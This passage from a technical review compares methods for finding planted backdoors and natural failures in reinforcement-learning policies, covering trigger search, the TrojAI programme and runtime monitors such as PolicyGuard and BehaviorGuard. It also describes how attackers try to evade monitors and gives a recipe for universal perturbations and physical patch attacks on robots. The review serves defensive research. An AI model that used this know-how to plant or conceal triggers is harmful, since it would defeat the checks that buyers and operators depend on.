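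However, the theorem concerns a trainer who deliberately builds an undetectable backdoor into the model, so it does not show that ordinary poisoned training produces one. An attacker who only alters data or rewards has to accept whatever trigger the network learns, and these learned triggers have often been broad. *BAFFLE*'s triggers tolerated noise, and the backdoors in the Plan2Cleanse experiments responded to many different move sequences.

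The attacker also has to deliver the secret pattern accurately. This is easy when submitting a digital image, but much harder through a robot's noisy camera or when the attacker controls only part of the observation. Even if black-box tests can't detect a backdoor, someone who can read the weights may still be able to. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors remain undetectable even then, but only for certain simpler models and training methods, not for deep networks in general.

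Backdoors can defeat current searches without cryptography. PolicyCleanse had already failed on programmed backdoors, and Neural Cleanse also failed on them in tests by Guo and Huang. Neural Cleanse had an average AUC of 0.714 on patch backdoors that the network had learned. On the programmed ones, a black-box version scored exactly 0.500 in all three games, no better than guessing. The two scores come from different versions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the programming. SHINE kept an AUC of about 0.8 on programmed backdoors, probably because its recordings already contain the trigger.

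### What the TrojAI programme found

The broadest evidence on trigger search comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in its competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, is much faster because it does not run the model, but it works best on small models and when the tester has a reference set of other models. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the weights is too small to stand out.

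Trigger inversion needs a lot of computation, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt their methods from one kind of model to another. Reese and colleagues warn that a detector that works on images often fails on language. They consider existing detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models because these models accept too many possible inputs and can have triggers as subtle as an abstract concept. They also conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty after finding it.

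The programme's overall verdict covers images, text and large language models as well as reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about policies. The reinforcement learning rounds used small grid worlds with lava and in-distribution triggers. Vyas and colleagues report that this challenge provided 300 models for training and testing detectors. Acharya and colleagues reported success in two of these rounds in 2023. They measured how sensitive a policy's predicted advantages are to changes in each part of its observation, and used these sensitivities to identify the inputs the trigger affects.

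This shows that in-distribution triggers can leave traces that a detector can learn to recognise. But participants could train their detectors on many policies for a similar task, while a buyer usually has only the policy they want to check. For a driving policy, training hundreds of clean and backdoored examples would cost far more than most buyers could afford. Vyas and colleagues consider the approach impractical for this reason.

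### Monitoring the policy in use

Reese and colleagues recommend combining tests with filtering and monitoring after deployment. Runtime monitoring does not require guessing the trigger in advance, because the attacker eventually has to show it. It is therefore useful against triggers that a search cannot reach, as long as the policy's behaviour changes noticeably when the trigger appears.

PolicyGuard, which Guo and Huang presented in 2026, learns normal behaviour from 20,000 episodes in a clean environment. At each new step, it estimates its model's uncertainty about the current observation and action, which is high when the step is unlike anything in those episodes. The model requires complete episodes, so PolicyGuard fills in the unknown future with the endings of earlier episodes and averages the results. It doesn't need the policy's weights or value network.

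PolicyGuard's average AUC was about 0.86 whether the trigger was a patch or an opponent's moves, and slightly higher when the backdoor was programmed. The false alarms are a bigger concern. On a more recent attack, it caught 75% to 80% of the triggered steps but wrongly flagged about 10% of the normal ones. At that rate, an ordinary 200-step episode would have about 20 false alarms, so an operator could not stop the policy at every alarm.

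Yu and colleagues' BehaviorGuard instead watches the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. Its score for a step is

½ Σ ((p_k − μ_k) / σ_k)², summed over all actions k

where p_k is the current probability of action k, and μ_k and σ_k are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. Suppose a policy has three actions with mean probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 give a score of 0.75, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 12.25. If the score stays above a threshold for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing the policy's action half of the time. In the Atari games, the replacement is the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

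This monitoring added only about 18% to the running time, and BehaviorGuard had the best results on all the non-standard backdoors in the table above. But the replacement action does not depend on the current state, so it is likely to help only if episodes unfold in much the same way each time. That may be true of some Atari games, but it is not true of driving in traffic.

Yu and colleagues also report that backdoored policies choose actions with slightly different probabilities even when the trigger is absent. If this held generally, a tester could detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. But the direction of the difference varies. The scores of backdoored policies were more spread out than those of clean ones in Breakout and more concentrated in sumo wrestling. A tester would also need a clean policy for comparison, and two clean policies from separate training runs may differ.

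Attackers can adapt to monitors too. Guo and Huang tried to train backdoored policies whose harmful actions PolicyGuard would not flag. In the two games they tested, training either failed to implant the backdoor or noticeably worsened the policy's normal play. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested BehaviorGuard against an attacker who tries to keep its score low.

A monitor also has to react before the damage is done. BehaviorGuard's five-step delay may be short enough in Breakout, where TrojDRL's patch took at least 20 frames on average to make the player lose a life. But a car travelling at 30 m/s and making ten decisions per second would cover 15 metres in five steps.

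## Injected backdoors and natural failures compared

Researchers have mostly tested fuzzers on clean policies and trigger searches on backdoored ones. Planted backdoors and natural failures differ in whether a search can produce the input that causes the failure, whether anything guides the search towards that input, and whether the result shows who or what caused the failure. A tester needs to know these differences to choose between the two methods.

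### Which failures a search can reach

A fuzzer can find only failures that occur under conditions it can set up. In CARLA, Kang and colleagues let the fuzzers change 63 of the 66 numbers that describe a test, which cover the route, the weather, the car's initial state and the positions of other vehicles. Such a search could find a backdoor triggered by an unusual kind of weather, but not one triggered by a sticker on a stop sign, because none of the numbers describes stickers. A tester could add stickers to the simulator, but no starting condition can put a patch into the observation itself, so this kind of fuzzer can never activate a patch trigger.

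Testers can reach only some rare-state triggers by search. A search over layouts can produce the lava cross but not the missing Breakout tile that Vyas and colleagues used, because the game's mechanics do not allow it. Even a reachable trigger can take too long to find. If one random start in 10,000 contains the trigger, a tester needs about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. At the speeds in Kang and colleagues' comparison, this would take about 50 minutes for the walker but almost a week in CARLA.

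Trigger searches also miss some failures. BIRD changes what the policy observes but not the physical world, so it cannot find a series of bumps that trips the walker. Searches that control an opponent can find both natural failures and planted backdoors, because an opponent's legal moves can trigger both KataGo's weakness to rings of stones and BackdooRL's backdoors. This makes these searches more useful, but their results are harder to interpret because a failure they find could be either kind.

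### How much near misses help

Natural failures usually come with near misses. A walker that falls on one slope will often stumble on a slightly gentler one, which lowers its return, so a fuzzer can store that slope and mutate it further. A well-made backdoor trigger may have no effect until it is almost complete, leaving the fuzzer with little to guide its search.

A search for a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in an 84 × 84 greyscale image, a common input size for Atari policies, has to cover 82 × 82 = 6,724 positions. Each of the patch's nine pixels can have 256 values, which gives 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, patterns. Together, that makes about 3 × 10²⁵ combinations of position and pattern. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about a billion years to try them all.

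If each correct pixel had a visible effect, the tester could find the nine pixels one at a time. The numbers of options for each pixel would then add instead of multiply, so the search would take at most 9 × 256 = 2,304 tries per position, or about 15.5 million in total.

Even without such feedback, 3 × 10²⁵ is far too high for most learned backdoors, because it assumes that only one exact patch works. Suppose the attacker's patch is white, and the policy responds whenever all nine pixels are in the brighter half of the range. One random pattern in 2⁹ = 512 then works, so random patches in random positions would succeed after 6,724 × 512, or about 3.4 million, tries on average. If the patch belongs in a corner but also works one pixel away from either edge, four positions work and the average falls to about 860,000 tries, which would take about a quarter of an hour at a thousand tries per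 second. A tester who guessed that the patch was solid white would need at most 6,724 tries.

Neural Cleanse's misplaced patches and the success of random moves in the Plan2Cleanse experiments suggest that learned triggers are often this tolerant. But an attacker could try to make a trigger less tolerant, for example by including near-copies of the patch in training and rewarding normal play when they appear.

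Whether a tester notices a partial effect also depends on what they measure. A faint patch can raise the probability of the attacker's action without changing the return. Triggers made of an opponent's actions can give more warning. In BackdooRL's race between ant-like bodies, longer triggers did more damage, so a search might benefit from finding part of one. But some natural failures give almost no warning in the policy's estimates, as when KataGo loses a ring-shaped group of stones.

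### One pattern that defeats a clean policy

If a search finds a single pattern that makes a policy fail in almost any state, it is tempting to conclude that someone planted a backdoor. But clean policies can have the same weakness. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, attack them with universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns of small changes that work in many different states. Their main method needs white-box access and has three steps:

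1. Record one episode and keep the states in which the choice of action matters most.
2. Start with an empty pattern and go through these states. Whenever the policy still takes its usual action despite the pattern, add the smallest change that switches the action.
3. Limit the change to each pixel, and repeat until the pattern switches the action in 95% of the states.

They tested this attack on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, with policies from three training algorithms. When the attack changed no pixel by more than 1% of the brightness range, one Pong policy's average score over ten games fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible result, and a Freeway policy's score fell from 34 to 2.1. Random noise of the same strength did little damage. Computing the pattern for Pong took about 36 seconds. A policy trained to resist such attacks won every point in Pong at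 the 1% limit, but its average score fell to −20.6 at 2%.

These patterns cover the whole image, so they don't look like a planted patch. Researchers working on robots look for more compact patterns. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises a small patch to work from different viewpoints and in random positions. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), the attacker wraps a pattern around a ball, places it in the robot's workspace and improves the pattern using only the policy's outputs. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) studies a physical patch meant to work against several kinds of robot policy. The attacker places the patch near the object they want the robot to mishandle. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) instead perturbs the whole input, and targets policies that learned by imitation. None of these attacks requires access to training, so a patch that makes a robot fail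 is, on its own, weak evidence that anyone planted a backdoor.

### Natural backdoors in image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers encountered this problem several years ago and measured it on many more models than anyone has for policies. Their setting is different, though, because a classifier gives one answer per image and has no return.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 image and text models from the internet that nobody was known to have tampered with. They found 315 "natural backdoors", at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture forced the same wrong label on 93.8% of a standard set of 50,000 images. A planted patch shown for comparison covered 4.6%. Results like this undermine the main assumption of Neural Cleanse, that an unusually small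 patch is a sign of planting. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the natural ones.

Natural backdoors also caused many false alarms in the TrojAI competition. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one early round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In one clean model, two classes of traffic sign were both blue octagons with different central symbols. A small patch resembling one symbol could change the label, and two scanners, including Neural Cleanse, wrongly reported a planted backdoor. Allowing larger patches increased the number of false alarms. The planted polygon triggers in that round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels, but a scanner that searched for patches of up to 3,200 pixels could raise more than 400 false alarms among the clean models.

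EX-RAY is designed to separate the two kinds by comparing features inside the network. Given a trigger that makes the network classify images of class V as class T, it identifies two sets of neurons. One distinguishes ordinary images of V from images of T, and the other distinguishes ordinary images of V from images of V with the trigger. If the sets overlap a lot, the trigger probably works because it resembles T, so EX-RAY classifies it as natural. In the octagon example, the patch resembles the other sign's symbol. The method removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%.

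Applying this to policies would be difficult, because states that call for the same action may look different. In Pong, for example, the paddle should move up whenever the ball is above it, wherever the two are on the screen. A pattern that looks like a second ball would probably count as natural, and an unrelated square in the corner as injected, but many patterns would fall in between.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without strong assumptions about the data, planted triggers are indistinguishable from features that were already there. For example, a tennis ball acts as a natural trigger in models trained on ImageNet. The lava cross is a similar case for policies. It consists of ordinary lava and became a trigger only because the reward was altered during training. A tester who has only the finished policy cannot see that reward.

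Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit injected and natural backdoors equally, so a developer has reason to fix either before release. Reese and colleagues add that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. But the difference matters a great deal to a buyer deciding whether to trust the vendor's other policies. Liu and colleagues argue that users can work around natural backdoors but should not use a model with a planted one.

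### How BIRD and Plan2Cleanse treat clean policies

Chen and colleagues, who developed BIRD, assume that a pattern reconstructed from a clean policy will not lower its real reward. However, Tekgul and Marchal found harmful patterns for clean policies. Their pattern for Pong lowered the score by 42 points, the largest possible drop, so BIRD's reward-reduction score would be −1, past its threshold of −0.9. But BIRD might never find this pattern, because it searches for patterns that raise the predicted return and its size penalty discourages changes to the whole image.

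BIRD's own false alarms are more direct evidence that the assumption doesn't always hold. The clean policy it flagged in Qbert must have lost at least 90% of the maximum possible reward when BIRD added a pattern that was supposed to be harmless.

The reason may be that a policy and its value network can respond differently to the same pattern. Tekgul and Marchal attacked simulated walking robots by lowering the value network's prediction, but this did not necessarily make the robots act badly. The attack became effective only with changes 20 times larger than in the Atari games. BIRD has the reverse problem, since a higher prediction does not guarantee better actions.

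PolicyCleanse has the better evidence for triggers made of an opponent's moves. Guo and colleagues argue that the moves they find are not natural triggers, because no probing opponent learned to make a clean policy fail in the same way. They tested 50 clean policies in each of four games, so the argument is reasonable for short sequences of moves in those games. It does not rule out natural weaknesses that take longer to exploit, like the one in KataGo.

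The evidence for Plan2Cleanse is harder to assess. Chen and colleagues ran the full search on clean policies and found no triggers, but they don't report how many policies or attempts this involved. The rule for Ant accepts a sequence if the policy's return is more than four standard deviations below what is typical under random moves, with the standard deviation estimated from the median absolute deviation. If these returns were normally distributed, about one random sequence in 32,000 would pass. The main experiment used 500 random seeds with up to 1,000 episodes each. A clean-policy check of the same size would try up to 500,000 sequences, so about 16 should pass by chance, even if the search chose moves at random. Finding none suggests that the check was much smaller or that very low returns are rarer than a normal distribution predicts.

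A tester can also try the suspected trigger on other, independently trained policies. If it harms all of them, it probably exploits a natural weakness they share. If it harms only the suspect policy, a backdoor becomes more likely but is not proven, because a universal perturbation optimised for one clean policy may not work on another.

### The evidence for each method

| Method | What it varies | Access | What guides it | Natural failures | Planted backdoors |
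|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Starting conditions or an opponent's moves | Black-box | Nothing | Found more crashes than four of five fuzzers on two of three tasks | Random moves found triggers for 58.6% of seeds on Ant and 1.3% to 3% elsewhere |
| MDPFuzz | Starting conditions | Black-box, with the return | Low returns and unfamiliar states | Most crashes on all three tasks after revision, but Mazouni and Gotlieb found no consistent benefit from the density model | No known test |
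| Quality-diversity search | Starting conditions | Black-box, with the return | Lowest return for each type of behaviour | 12% to 206% more failures than random testing in its original evaluation | No known test |
| Failure predictors | Starting conditions | Training log | Similarity to earlier failures | First humanoid fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000 | No known test |
| PolicyCleanse | An opponent's moves | Black-box for detection | Rewards during and after the moves | Does not look for them; no false alarms on 50 clean policies per game | Found all 50 per game |
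| Plan2Cleanse | An opponent's moves | Black-box, with a simulator | Lowest return found so far | Does not look for them; no false alarms, but on an unknown number of clean policies | Found triggers for 73.5% to 99.7% of seeds |
| Neural Cleanse | Patches | Weights | Probability of the target action and patch size | Does not look for them; small natural patches can cause false alarms | Poor results on policies |
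| BIRD | Changes to the observation | Weights, value network and a clean environment | Predicted return | Does not look for them; some false alarms | Good on patches, weaker on opponents' moves |
| SHINE | Parts of recorded observations | Weights and recordings of an attack | Steps that best explain the failures | Does not look for them | Accurate on patches in its own evaluation, but another team could not reproduce its repairs |

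The last two columns are not directly comparable. Revised MDPFuzz's 11,945 crashes are inputs that made one walker policy fall during a 12-hour run. BIRD's F1 score is calculated over whole policies. Plan2Cleanse's 99.7% on Humanoid is the share of random seeds for which the search found at least one trigger. By that measure, all six methods in Kang and colleagues' comparison would probably score 100% on the walker, since even random testing soon finds a failure there.

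The two fields use different measures partly because researchers who plant backdoors know which policies contain them, so they can count how many a method misses. Nobody knows how many natural failures a policy has, so fuzzing researchers report how many they found but usually can't say what share of the total that is. If the starting state consists of only a few numbers, a tester can at least estimate the failure rate from a fine grid of starting states, as Mazouni and Gotlieb did in Lunar Lander.

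It is fairer to compare each search's speed with that of random testing on the same target. If every episode had the same chance of success, Plan2Cleanse's results on Humanoid would imply a chance of about 0.6% per episode, roughly 190 times the rate for random moves. On Ant, the chance would be only about three times the random rate. For natural failures, Uesato and colleagues' predictor found a humanoid fall about 3,300 times as fast as random testing, but it learned from records of the policy's training, which Plan2Cleanse does not need. The possible gain also depends on how rare the failure is. If a policy fails in 1.6% of random tests, random testing needs about 60 tests on average to find a failure, so no search can be more than about 60 times as fast.

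No published study appears to have run a general-purpose fuzzer such as MDPFuzz or CureFuzz on policies with planted backdoors. The closest evidence comes from the Plan2Cleanse experiments, where random moves varied an opponent's actions rather than the start of an episode. The lava grid world would suit a first comparison because its trigger is part of the starting layout and each test takes little compute. TrojAI has already provided hundreds of policies for similar grid worlds.
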